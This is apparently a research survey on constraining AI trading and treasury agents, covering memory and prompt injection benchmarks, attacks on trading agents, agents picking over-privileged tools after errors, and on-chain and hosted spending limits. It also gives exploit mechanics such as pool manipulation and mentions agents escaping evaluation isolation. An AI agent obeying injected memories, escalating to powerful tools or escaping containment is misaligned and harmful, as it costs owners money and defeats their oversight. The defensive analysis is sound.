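| Claude Sonnet 3.7, default | 2% | 75% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, security warning | 1% | 51% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | 1% | 40% | 75% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost always resisted prompt injection, even with the default prompt, but it accepted three-quarters of the false memories. With the best of the three prompts, it still accepted 40%. An owner who had tested only prompt injection might have wrongly concluded that the model needed no further protection.

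The benchmark's design may explain part of the gap. It placed retrieved memory beside the user's request, while prompt injections arrived in tool results, which models may trust less. It also assumed the attacker had already stored the false memory, so the rates measure what happens after a break-in or a message like the one on Discord has succeeded.

With the confirmation prompt, GPT-4o completed only 25 of the 135 ordinary tasks, probably because it stopped to ask a user who was not there. It might do better in a real deployment. Even with a live user, though, a model that looks for approval in its context can find a forged one. In the voting tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted 60% of false memories with the confirmation prompt, but only 31% with the security warning. One of the false memories in those tasks states that the action is already approved and needs no confirmation. If a policy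 layer waits for a signature from the owner's device, a forged approval in the model's context is not enough to authorize the action.

Training worked much better than prompting. An open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, was fine-tuned on 2,199 blockchain requests containing memory injections and 3,000 harmless tasks. In a separate test of 121 memory injections, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7% (two attacks), and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks. However, this test used only 31 single-step tasks, and the training examples contained the same general kind of attack. An attacker who finds one of the two injections that still work can also reuse it.

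### Portfolio losses in TradeTrap

CrAIBench counts successful attacks but doesn't measure their financial effect. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured how attacks affect a portfolio. They replayed one month of prices for about 100 large American technology and growth stocks, gave each agent $5,000, and ran one attack at a time. The "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while the "procedural" agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

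| Attack | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | +7.8% | +0.9% to +1.0% |
| Reversed signals in the agent's own prompt | +0.9% | +0.6% |
| Invented trades in its stored records | +1.9% | −0.2% |
| False report of its current holdings | +9.8% | −61.0% |

The researchers call the attack on the prompt "prompt injection", but they edited the agent's instructions directly, which an outsider usually cannot do. The adaptive agent then made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point held almost its entire portfolio in a single stock. A cap on turnover or on the share of the portfolio in any one stock would have limited this behaviour even if no one had detected the altered prompt.

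The procedural agent lost 61% because the false report always showed it holding a stock, which led it to keep selling. Short selling was allowed, so the agent owed more and more shares in a rising market, and its $5,000 shrank to about $1,930. The model could not guard against the error because its tools misreported its holdings, but the simulator kept a correct record in a file the attack did not touch. A policy layer that read this record could have refused the first sale of shares the agent did not own.

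The same attack raised the adaptive agent's return. A false report of zero holdings made the agent buy the same stock repeatedly, and the price happened to rise. The agent's largest position grew from 39% to 63% of the portfolio, but an owner who judged the agent by its profit would have seen nothing wrong.

These results are more illustrations than measurements. The simulation had no fees or slippage, which would have made the 391 trades more expensive. A real broker would also have demanded collateral for the short position and might have closed it early. The results tables give one figure for each condition, with no margin of error. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites newer studies of attacks on trading agents through false headlines and through misleading signals that spread from one agent to another.

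### Choosing more power than a task needs

An agent can also use excessive authority when nobody is attacking it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 scenarios, and 6 of them chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. Each scenario offers six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three have ordinary permissions, and three have broader access, make wider changes or bypass a safeguard. For example, an agent that has to record an employee's new manager can submit a normal personnel form or write directly to the database.

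The ordinary tools return a temporary error when the agent first calls them. The agent has five turns, and it fails if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed in 64.9% of the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10%.

Most of the failures of restraint followed a tool error. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at the outset in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Trading agents face similar conditions whenever a price service or an exchange is briefly unavailable. An agent with both a capped payment tool and a general signing tool may turn to the signing tool when the payment tool is briefly down.

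General safety training did not stop agents from choosing tools with more privileges than they needed. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests raised its refusal rate from 22% to 86%, but its rate of over-privileged choices also rose, from 50% to 61%. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from choosing a tool, because in these scenarios the user's request is harmless and the agent is allowed to use the powerful tool. Training on tool choice helped more and cut Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27%. Yang and colleagues also found that a prompt about least privilege became less effective as the ordinary tools kept failing.

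An owner can often prevent an agent from escalating to a powerful tool, such as a general signing tool, by not giving the agent that tool.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues designed elastic least privilege (October 2026) for agents that only occasionally need a powerful tool. The scheme gives the agent short leases and a limited budget of units that have no value outside the system. The owner limits what the agent can lease, and the agent sees how many units each lease uses before it chooses. It can also return authority early to save units.

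The price per minute of everything the agent has leased is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …).

Here w is the power of each permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world. The price is 1.5 times the basic price if the session has involved one of these three, and 3 times if it has involved two. The system never grants the third, even if the agent has given back the earlier permissions, because the information it read may still be in its memory.

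In a simulated example, a coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills by 5 units a minute. Repairing a program uses 93 units if the agent starts with read access, requests write access only when it has a fix, and gives up both afterwards. It uses 240 units if the agent requests both at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes. In a second run, the agent obeys a malicious instruction to publish its user's private code. It gains access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out, but a ban on combining certain permissions stops it from publishing anything.

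The limits on leases and spending would hold even if the model ignored every price, as long as the agent could reach the resources only through the system that issues the permissions. But they restrict how much authority the agent holds and for how long, not how much money it moves. An agent with one minute of unlimited transfer authority could empty a treasury, so a treasury would still need a cap in dollars. Parkinson and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend forbidding actions that cannot be undone or requiring approval each time.

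The proposal as a whole is untested. Its example is a simulation with illustrative parameters, and nobody has reported a working version with leases and an enforced budget.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of it by adding a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to every tool in the same 544 scenarios. The study did not enforce these labels, so the agents could ignore them. It covered eight models and 27,456 runs in October 2026. For five larger models, the table gives the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool at any point. The instruction was a short prompt about least privilege that included advice to retry ordinary tools first.

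| Model | No signal | Cost shown | Instruction | Both | Completed without a powerful tool, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 77% | 69% | 57% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77% | 73% | 54% | 39% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63% | 71% | 67% | 51% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 20% |

These rates are higher than those of Yang and colleagues because they include agents that used a powerful tool after trying all the ordinary ones. Those agents still didn't need it, since every ordinary tool worked on a second attempt. Under their stricter count, showing the cost cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate from 38% to 19%, but most of the drop came from delay. The agent tried more of the ordinary tools, met an error each time, and then used the powerful one anyway.

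The labels themselves had an effect, since irrelevant notes about response times in the same format did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any model. Combining the cost labels with the instruction worked better than the labels alone for all five models, but three still used a powerful tool in 39% to 57% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did, but it often stopped after the errors and left the task unfinished. For a treasury, stopping is usually the safer failure, although a missed payment or unpaid loan can also be costly.

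### Simulated wallets and fixed attacks

These percentages don't measure how likely a real agent is to lose money. CrAIBench's 564 attacks were chosen by its designers, and nobody knows how often real attackers try each kind. The 544 tool scenarios contain no treasury transfers, although some involve finance and company administration.

Fixed attacks are also easier to resist than an attacker who adapts. CrAIBench wrapped its prompt injections in a message that had worked well in an earlier benchmark. Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted about 99% of the injections worded this way, but an attacker would keep rewording them until something worked. A high success rate for a fixed attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a low one may only mean that the attack was out of date.

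Simulated tools leave out much of what makes real transactions difficult. In the tool scenarios, an error always disappears on the second attempt, so retrying is always the right choice. In a real market, the ordinary tool may keep failing while prices move, and a more powerful one may sometimes be justified. The simulations also have no other traders who react to the agent's orders, and usually no policy layer that restricts the wallet. The experiments measure how often the model makes a bad request, but provide little evidence of how much a well-restricted wallet would lose.

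Results can also change with the setup. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 55.9% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues got 12.9% with the same scenarios and measure, but a different tool order and different software running the model. An owner should be cautious about applying a benchmark score to an agent with its own tools, prompts and memory.

Models also change quickly. CrAIBench tested models that are now old, and the newest experiment used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft its privilege labels but did not test how that model chooses tools. Newer models may well do better, but the owner would have to confirm this after every change of model, whereas a cap in the policy layer stays the same.

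### Better models or untrusted models

Researchers disagree about how to respond to this evidence. Patlan and colleagues put most of their hope in training models to have a sense of fiduciary duty, so that they would judge a transfer as a professional auditor might. They consider allowlists impractical for people who often pay new addresses, and note that an attacker may be able to alter the list. They also think frequent confirmations defeat the purpose of automation. In addition to training, they call for systems that isolate memory and protect it from tampering.

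*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, takes the opposite starting point. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and places the decisive checks outside the model. Its main evidence against relying on the model is that attackers repeatedly defeated defences built into image-recognition models, and persistent attackers have done the same with language models. The paper conjectures that attackers will always be able to defeat defences that teach a model to separate instructions from data. The small number of attacks that still worked after training in CrAIBench neither confirms nor refutes this conjecture, because nobody adapted the attacks to the trained model.

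External limits can also fail. The paper describes a coding agent, Claude Code, that asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains. However, its designers had exempted a simple network command that an attacker could use to leak secrets. In another case, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The policy layer therefore has to withstand the agent itself, and it should be small enough for people to check thoroughly.

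The harder objection is that somebody has to write the rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that users often describe tasks incompletely, and that software that fills the gaps from the agent's context may pick up an attacker's text. This is a serious obstacle for a general assistant that reads e-mail, writes code and books travel. Rules for a treasury are easier to write, because its owner can limit the amount, token and recipient of each transfer without predicting every task. If the agent needs to pay new addresses, the owner can still use an allowlist but allow, say, $500 a day to unlisted recipients and require a signature for anything more.

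The two approaches also protect against different things. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent can reach $2 million and 2 in 121 attacks on it succeed, as with the trained model in CrAIBench. If a successful attack takes everything, the expected loss is about $33,000 per attempt, and the attacker can try again. With a cap of $5,000 in any 24 hours, the first day's loss is at most $5,000 even if every attack succeeds. With both the training and the cap, the expected loss from a single attempt on that day is about $83. Better training makes the cap less likely to be needed, but only the cap gives the owner a maximum loss that does not depend on the attacker's skill.

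Permission limits don't ensure that an agent chooses well among the transactions they allow. In TradeTrap, the adaptive agent earned 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with false news. The difference came from ordinary trades in permitted stocks, which neither an allowlist nor a transfer cap would have blocked.

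## On-chain permissions for treasury managers

Blockchain projects had to limit human treasury managers before they had to limit AI agents. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members vote on decisions and use smart contracts to carry them out. Voting on every trade would be far too slow, so some DAOs hire a professional manager to trade for them, but they don't want the manager to be able to take the money. The Zodiac Roles Modifier is a smart contract that checks each transaction the manager proposes and passes on only those the DAO has permitted. Transactions signed with an AI agent's delegated key can go through the same contract.

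### How the ENS endowment limits its manager

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) registers readable names for blockchain addresses. Its DAO holds an endowment in a Safe, a widely used multisignature wallet that is also a smart account. The investment firm kpk, formerly karpatkey, manages the endowment.

A Safe's owners can enable modules, separate contracts that can make the Safe act without its usual signatures. Gnosis Guild released the first version of one such module, the Roles Modifier, in late 2022 and later rewrote it completely. *The Smart Contracts Defending Access to Your Funds* (2025) describes a role as a list of permitted actions. kpk sends its transactions to the Roles Modifier, which can check them against kpk's role.

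ENS DAO publishes its lists of permitted actions. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.27] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey* lets the manager call the deposit, withdraw and redeem functions in three markets of the lending service Fluid. Another update lets the manager sell SPK and MORPHO tokens for any of four dollar stablecoins.

The policy has to specify the recipient as well as the function. In lending markets of this type, the withdraw function usually takes the recipient's address as an argument, so a manager with unrestricted use of it could withdraw the endowment's deposit straight to his own wallet.

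Only the DAO can widen the role. Tally's *[EP 6.38] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey* (2026) records a change that members approved in March 2026, with 1.22 million votes for and almost none against. Before an earlier change, *Auditing Steps* gave voters instructions for comparing the old and new policies side by side, with additions in green and removals in red. ENS decided to publish an independent audit with each update.

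The March update also disabled the first version of the module. ENS had left it active when moving to the second version, to avoid disruption, according to ENS DAO's *[EP 5.12] [Executable] Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions*. While both were active, tightening a rule in one did not tighten it in the other.

### One call, step by step

Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* gives the example of a swap on Balancer, an Ethereum exchange, with the ENS endowment's address as the treasury. The manager may swap WETH, a token version of ether, for the dollar stablecoin DAI, or DAI for WETH. The module handles such a call in six steps.

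1. **Role.** The manager's key sends the proposed call to the module under a particular role. The module checks that the key belongs to that role.
2. **Target contract.** The module checks that the role may call Balancer's contract. It refuses any contract the role does not list.
3. **Function.** The first four bytes of the call's data identify the function, and the module looks up the rules for it.
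4. **Conditions.** The rest of the data contains the arguments. The module decodes them and works through a tree of conditions, which can require an exact value, a maximum, or one of several alternatives. Here the pool must be the WETH/DAI pool, each token must be WETH or DAI, and both the sender and the recipient must be the treasury.
5. **Allowance.** If a condition refers to a spending allowance, the module checks that enough of it remains.
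6. **Execution or refusal.** If every check passes, the module makes the Safe carry out the swap. Otherwise the whole transaction fails, no tokens move, and the manager loses only the network fee.

The recipient condition lets the manager trade but not withdraw funds. The manager chooses when to swap, but Balancer always sends the proceeds to the treasury.

Gnosis Guild's *Allowances* lists five fields for an allowance: the unused balance, the amount of each refill, the time between refills, the maximum that can build up, and the time of the last refill. The module deducts the amount used only after the call has succeeded, so a failed trade doesn't reduce the balance. An allowance never refills if the time between refills is set to zero, which suits a single project.

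The maximum deserves as much attention as the refill. If the allowance can build up to M and gains r after each interval of length W, the most an agent can use in a time T is

M + r(⌊T/W⌋ + 1).

When the maximum M equals the refill r, this is the loss bound for a fixed reset. With a refill of 10 WETH a day and a maximum of 10, an agent whose access ends after 60 hours can use up to 40 WETH. If the owner raises the maximum to 70 so that unused allowance carries over for a week, the agent can use up to 100 WETH, including 70 in the first minute.

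### A policy for one swap

Gnosis Guild's example restricts the tokens and the recipient but not the amount or the price. The table gives a stricter policy for an agent that only needs to swap WETH for DAI.

| Part of the call | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Only the agent's delegated key belongs to it | Keeps the permission away from other keys |
| Target and function | The swap function of Balancer's contract, with no ether attached | Excludes every other action |
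| Pool | The WETH/DAI pool | Excludes pools that an attacker creates |
| Tokens | Sell WETH, buy DAI | Stops the agent from trading back and forth |
| Type of order | The agent fixes the amount it sells | Makes the price argument a minimum return |
| Amount | Within an allowance of 10 WETH, which refills by 10 every 24 hours up to a maximum of 10 | Limits turnover |
| Minimum return | At least 99% of the WETH's value at an independent price | Limits slippage |
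| Sender and recipient | The treasury's Safe | Forces the proceeds back to the treasury |
| Form of payment | DAI tokens, not a credit held inside Balancer | Keeps the proceeds where the owner expects them |

The treasury also has to approve Balancer to spend its WETH. The owner can do this directly, or the role can include a second permission that fixes the spender and the amount.

The minimum-return rule uses WithinRatio, a feature described in preview documentation for version 3 of the module. Gnosis Guild's *Price Adapters* explains that a separate contract fetches a price, usually from an on-chain price feed, and converts both amounts to the same unit before the module compares them. Balancer then refuses to complete the swap for less than the minimum. In version 2, an owner could write a custom condition to do the same job. Price adapters also let a single budget in dollars cover several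 tokens, so the agent can't use up a separate allowance for each.

### Delegated keys and Squads

A smart account can apply similar rules in its own validation code, without a separate module for managers. Developers often call the delegated key a session key because it works only for a limited period. These rules have no single standard format, so a policy written for one provider's accounts may not work with another's.

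Two Ethereum proposals are meant to make such permissions portable. Under ERC-7715, an application or agent requests a permission through the user's wallet, where the user approves or refuses it. Under ERC-7710, the agent later presents its delegation to a contract, which checks the terms and makes the account act. Both proposals date from 2024 and were still drafts in 2025, but wallets have begun to offer these features.

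MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference* describes one of these permissions, a limit on transfers of a token in each period. The limit resets at fixed intervals rather than using a rolling window. This type of permission suits an agent that pays bills, but an agent that swaps tokens also needs conditions on the exchange, the price and the recipient of the proceeds.

Squads, a multisignature wallet on Solana, offers spending limits with a similar purpose. Its members vote to let a named key withdraw a set amount of one token, either once or every day, week or month, without further signatures. They can also list the permitted destinations, but an empty list allows any address, which is a dangerous default for an agent.

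A Squads spending limit can't enforce the swap policy in the table because it covers only transfers. As a workaround, the owner can give the agent a small trading wallet and make it the only permitted destination, but this leaves the money in that wallet unprotected. If the wallet holds $5,000 and the limit allows transfers of up to $1,000 a day, a thief with the agent's key can take the $5,000 at once and another $1,000 at each reset until someone removes the limit.

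### Where correct rules still leak value

A policy can work exactly as written and still let an agent lose money. The simplest case is a policy that lets the agent choose the minimum price for a trade. Gnosis Guild's published example lets the agent sell WETH for almost nothing, provided the treasury receives the proceeds. An accomplice can then profit through a sandwich attack. The independent price floor in the table prevents this, but the treasury then depends on a price feed that can be late, wrong or unavailable, and the agent can't trade tokens that have no reliable feed.

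A price floor is useless if it is calculated from the current price in the pool where the agent trades. Suppose a constant-product pool holds 1,000 WETH and 2.7 million DAI, which makes one WETH worth 2,700 DAI. Ignoring fees, selling 10 WETH should bring in about 26,700 DAI. An attacker first sells 1,000 WETH into the pool for 1.35 million DAI, which reduces the price to 675 DAI. The treasury then gets only about 6,700 DAI for its 10 WETH. The attacker buys back the 1,000 WETH for about 1.33 million DAI and keeps roughly 20,000 DAI, which is the treasury's loss. The treasury's trade would still have met a floor of 99% of the pool's current price, since it received 99.5% of the reduced price.

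An average price over, say, half an hour is harder to manipulate because the attacker has to hold the false price while other traders profit from correcting it. But the average lags behind the market, so the policy may refuse fair trades when prices fall quickly and selling is most urgent. The check can also be faulty. In an audit of contracts belonging to Olas, a project that builds infrastructure for autonomous agents, Code4rena (2026) found a broken average-price check that left the slippage limits ineffective.

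Attackers can also create their own pools. On 25 May 2026, attackers took about $3.2 million from 86 Safes through the SquidRouterModule, as CryptoNinjas' *$3.2M Vanishes in 2 Hours* (2026) reports. They made the wallets swap their assets for a nearly worthless token in pools the attackers controlled. The wallets received the token, so a rule that sent all proceeds back to the owner would not have helped. A list of permitted tokens and pools would have blocked the swaps, if the module had applied one. But the owner must approve each addition to such a list, and ENS, for example, needs a vote even to let its manager trade one more token.

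Small losses can pass every check and add up. If the policy in the table allows 10 WETH a day and the agent loses 1% on each trade, the treasury loses about $270 a day at $2,700 per WETH, or nearly $100,000 a year. A lower turnover limit reduces this loss but makes it harder to leave a bad investment. At 10 WETH a day, selling 1,000 WETH takes 100 days. Capping swaps tightly while leaving withdrawals from lending markets uncapped helps, as long as the withdrawn money can only return to the treasury.

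Unlimited token approvals are another weakness. A treasury may grant one to an exchange contract to avoid a new approval before every trade. An attacker who later finds a flaw in that contract may be able to take every approved token in the treasury. Approvals have long been part of treasury permissions, and *Self Audit*, a review of an early ENS update, lists token approvals to outside contracts alongside changes to the manager's role. Approving only the amount of the next trade removes most of the risk, but adds a call and raises the network fee each time.

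Many lending and staking contracts are upgradeable, so their developers can replace the code without changing the address. The allowlist names only the address, so it still allows calls after the code has changed. If the contract exposes which code it is using, a custom condition can block new deposits after an upgrade until the owner has reviewed it. The condition should not apply to withdrawals, because the treasury may need to withdraw its money quickly after a bad upgrade. It also doesn't protect money already in the contract, so the owner needs to limit how much each service may hold. The condition interrupts deposits even after harmless upgrades, and both measures may reduce the treasury's returns.

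Calls that are safe individually can also be harmful in combination. Suppose an agent may deposit ether as collateral, borrow DAI worth up to 80% of it, and swap DAI for ether. By repeating these three permitted steps, it can turn 100 ETH into nearly 500 ETH with a debt worth almost 400 ETH. A 10% fall in the price of ether would then erase about half of the original value, before any penalty when the lending contract sells the collateral. The module's own allowances can count calls and amounts across transactions, but Gnosis Guild warns that custom conditions must not keep running records, because they can't detect whether the transaction will succeed. The safest remedy is not to permit borrowing. A strategy that needs it would then require the owner's signature for each loan.

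A manager's permissions can also combine with powers it holds outside the policy. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.41] [Executable] Endowment permissions to KPK*, a 2026 proposal, would let kpk deposit in two vaults called "kpk USDT Prime" on the lending service Morpho. A vault's curator chooses which loans the vault makes. If kpk is the curator, as the name suggests, it would control both the deposit and what happens to the money afterwards, which is more authority than its written role shows. There is no sign that kpk has misused such a position, and the DAO can see the vaults' names before it votes. The DAO could avoid the overlap by choosing vaults with an unrelated curator, though it may have to give up a product that suits its strategy.

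### Audits, bugs and losses

The largest known loss through the Roles Modifier was apparently a failure of policy, since the role's permissions were too broad. On 16 November 2026, a thief took about $6.45 million from a Safe whose owner has not been named publicly. Zodiac said the module had worked as intended and the thief had probably obtained a role member's long-standing key, according to Whale Alert's *Safe wallet reportedly drained of $6.45M after likely role member key compromise* (2026). CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) points out that one such key can bypass the signatures the Safe normally requires.

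About $4.3 million of the loss was in the stablecoin USDC. If the role had needed to pay outside addresses, an allowance of $100,000 a day with no carry-over would have limited the USDC loss to $200,000 in the first 24 hours. If the role had only needed to trade, a recipient condition would have blocked direct withdrawals.

The code can fail too. On 1 June 2026, attackers exploited a bug in two Zodiac modules, Roles and Delay, that the payment-card company Gnosis Pay used in its customers' wallets. The company's *Post-Mortem* (Youngman, 2026) says they took about $1.5 million and left another $300,000 inaccessible. Gnosis repaid the users.

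The bug was in the code that identified who had authorised a transaction. When the signer is itself a contract, the module calls that contract to check the signature. The faulty code read the returned value but did not check whether the call had failed. The attackers deployed a contract designed to fail while returning the code for "valid", which let them queue withdrawals from other people's wallets.

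The Delay module is supposed to give an owner time to cancel a bad transaction. CertiK's *GnosisPay Incident Analysis* (2026) found that the attackers queued 41 transactions and waited days before executing them. The company had a chance to prevent the loss during those days, but nobody was watching the queue. Youngman's timeline starts with an alert about the first large transfer, when the money was already moving.

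A narrow role should limit the damage from a bug like this, because someone who impersonates a member still has to satisfy the role's conditions. The module cannot protect the treasury if the bug is in those conditions.

The developers had introduced the fault in October 2023. Verichains' *Gnosis Pay Exploit* (2026) reports that they fixed it in a newer software package in February 2026 but did not warn users of the old one, and that contracts already in use stayed vulnerable. After the attack, Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* (2026) listed versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of the Roles Modifier as affected and advised most users to remove the module. ENS had upgraded its module in March, but it is unclear whether the endowment was using an affected version in June. The firms G0 Group and Omniscia audited version 2 of the module, but it is unclear whether they examined a release with the fault.

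Other modules have had cruder faults. SquidRouterModule, which was unrelated to Zodiac, accepted publicly visible text as proof of authority. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Safe nuevamente bajo ataque pierde 305.000 dólares en criptoactivos* that two Safes lost 114 ETH, about $305,000, in October 2026 because an external module accepted calls from anyone. Every enabled module is another way into the treasury, so owners should remove any they no longer need.

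### From human managers to AI agents

The ENS endowment shows that a restricted manager can still act quickly. In April 2026, after an attack involving the token rsETH, the endowment's manager, kpk, withdrew from several positions as a precaution. kpk's *rsETH Exploit* says that it did so entirely through its existing permissions and that the endowment lost nothing. This is kpk's own account, and the endowment held no rsETH directly, so the episode is better evidence that the arrangement allows fast action than that it resists theft.

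The endowment's record also reflects management by people. No comparable public record exists for an AI agent working under the Roles Modifier, and nobody has established whether the key in the November theft belonged to a person, a simple bot or an agent. The module enforces its conditions the same way no matter who or what proposes the call, so the evidence about enforcement applies to agents too.

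A human manager's other safeguards may not carry over to an agent. A firm like kpk has a reputation and a contract to lose, which discourages it from accepting terrible prices or trading with an accomplice. An agent that has read an attacker's instructions lacks this deterrent, and it can repeat a small loss thousands of times. A DAO might reasonably let a trusted firm choose its own minimum prices, but should not let an agent do so. kpk also acts through its own Safe, whereas an agent often signs with a single key.

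One way to combine the two is to place the agent below a human manager. *[BIP-842] Deploy kpk Sub-Roles architecture*, a proposal to the DAO that governs Balancer, describes narrower roles called Swapper and Disassembler, which kpk could create and update without a new vote each time. An agent could hold a role like Swapper while people at kpk kept the wider manager role. If the agent's calls also have to pass the DAO's checks on kpk, a mistake by kpk can't give the agent more power than kpk has. But the DAO would no longer review each change to the agent's role, so it should set kpk's limits assuming that an agent may one day use all of kpk's permissions.

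A delay is harder to reconcile with fast management. In 2026, katherine.eth, in *[Draft] [Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO*, proposed a timelock for the endowment's transactions. Delaying every transaction would give the DAO time to stop a bad one, but it would have slowed kpk's withdrawals in April. An owner can avoid most of this conflict by delaying new permissions and payments to outside addresses, while letting money return from an investment to the treasury immediately.

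## Spending limits in hosted agent wallets and brokerage accounts

The Roles Modifier enforces its rules on the blockchain, whereas in a hosted product, a company's server checks each request before signing a transaction or placing an order. The owner needs no policy code but has to trust the company to apply the limits. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* that at least 10 retail brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026. All of them kept the agent's money separate from the client's other funds.

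### What the products allow

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers Agent Wallets that an agent operates by typing commands. Circle's *Custom policies* describes caps per transaction, day, week and month, and optional lists of permitted or forbidden recipients and contracts. If the owner sets no limit, the agent can move up to 100 USDC a month. This default is sensible because it protects owners who never open the settings.

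The caps count only USDC and EURC, a euro stablecoin, although Circle's *Agent Wallets* lists ether and other tokens among the assets the wallet can hold. A cap in SOL would have failed to protect Lobstar Wilde's tokens for the same reason. Even a wallet that starts with only USDC can build up an uncapped balance. If the agent buys $100 of ether every month, each purchase counts towards the cap, but after a year the agent could send away $1,200 of ether at once without any of it counting. The owner can prevent this by regularly moving purchased tokens to another wallet.

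Circle counts a token approval at its full amount, as the loss bound requires, but its server checks only requests that pass through it, so a contract with an older approval can still take tokens from the wallet. The list of permitted contracts covers the contract the agent calls, but not the spender named in an approval. If the list includes the USDC contract, which a swap usually needs, the agent can approve any spender unless a recipient list forbids it. An agent that swaps tokens therefore needs both lists.

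Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, launched Agent OS on 20 August 2026. It connects AI applications such as ChatGPT and Claude Code to a sub-account that holds only what the owner puts there. The owner cannot give the agent permission to withdraw, so it cannot send money to an outside address. It can trade, including on margin and in futures if the owner allows it. Binance sets no separate cap on how much the agent may trade or lose, according to Cadena 3's *Binance permite a agentes de IA operar*, which draws on a TechCrunch interview with the company.

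Binance also has an Agentic Wallet, a separate product for trading on blockchains. *Binance Unveils Keyless AI Wallet For Web3* (Bondarev, 2026) lists spending caps, token restrictions and approved addresses among the wallet's features. These caps may not apply to Agent OS.

Coinbase, an American exchange, offers two wallets that give agents very different powers. In the first, the agent can only pay for online services that use x402, a protocol for automatic payments between programs. The owner sets a cap per call and per session, and Coinbase does not let the agent change the caps, add funds or send money to an address of its choice. The second is a command-line wallet that, according to Coinbase, lets the agent send money to others and trade tokens. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* lists caps per session and per transaction for this wallet. A session cap does not limit total spending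 if the agent can start new sessions by itself, because it gets a fresh allowance each time.

The table compares three of these products. A dash marks a point that Coinbase's guide to the payments wallet does not cover.

| | Circle Agent Wallets | Binance Agent OS | Coinbase payments wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on amount | Per transaction, day, week and month, for USDC and EURC only | The balance of the sub-account | Per call and per session |
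| Limits on recipients and assets | Optional lists of recipients and contracts | No outside recipients; the owner chooses the kinds of trading | Only services that use x402 |
| Default | 100 USDC a month | An empty sub-account | – |
| Can the agent withdraw? | Yes, within the limits | No | No, it can only pay for services |
| Who changes the limits | Whoever enters a code sent to the owner's email | The owner, by moving funds or reconnecting the agent | The owner, in the wallet's own interface |
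| How access ends | Logging out, or after 28 days | Disconnection or an emergency stop | – |
| Who bears a loss | The user; Circle's liability is at most $250 | The user | – |

Binance's emergency stop disconnects every agent, cancels all orders and closes all positions in the sub-account in a single step. This is similar to the kill function and shutdown arrangements in RTS 6. Closing positions in a fast market can be expensive, so the owner may prefer to disconnect the agent and sell more slowly.

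With Circle, the owner ends a session by running a logout command, but it is unclear whether this also disables a session secret that a thief has already copied. If it does not, the thief could keep spending for up to 28 days. A cap of $500 a day alone would allow a loss of about $14,000 in that time. Adding a cap of $2,000 a month would reduce this to $2,000, or $4,000 if the monthly allowance resets during those 28 days.

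### What the terms promise

Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) make the user responsible for everything the agent does, even after malware or prompt injection has compromised it. Circle does not guarantee that its spending limits will stop every unintended transaction, citing race conditions as one reason. In a race condition, two requests arrive so close together that the server checks both before recording either. Two $400 payments could then both pass under a $500 cap, because neither has been counted when the other is checked.

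Circle also warns that it may be unable to enforce a limit if the payment amount is unknown when the agent authorises it. The user may then receive only a notification, possibly after the payment. Circle cannot reverse a transaction, and its terms limit its total liability to $250, even if a $5,000 cap fails and the agent spends $50,000.

Binance likewise makes users bear the losses from their agents' decisions. It monitors an agent's orders but cannot see the information and reasoning behind them, which stay inside the user's AI application (Binance, 2026). An order based on an attacker's false news may therefore look to Binance like any other order. The order checks that American brokers must make also do not limit a customer's losses to what the customer can afford.

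The law may not let providers exclude all liability. Chepkova notes that regulators have not yet decided whether an agent that finds a trade, assesses its risk and opens the position is still using a service that only executes orders. If they classify this as investment advice, the provider might owe its customers more. For now, an owner should plan on bearing the whole loss. It is safest to assume that this could be the full balance the agent can reach, since the server's cap will usually work but could fail.

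### A separately funded account

The simplest limit is to give the agent its own account and put in only what the owner can afford to lose. This makes the reachable balance B small in the formula for the loss bound. The limit does not depend on a price feed, a list of tokens or a correct count of past spending. It also holds if the provider's caps fail, as long as the agent cannot access the owner's other money. Binance enforces this separation by making the owner transfer funds into the sub-account by hand.

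If an agent loses its $1,000 in an hour, the empty account also forces it to stop and gives the owner a reason to find out why before sending more.

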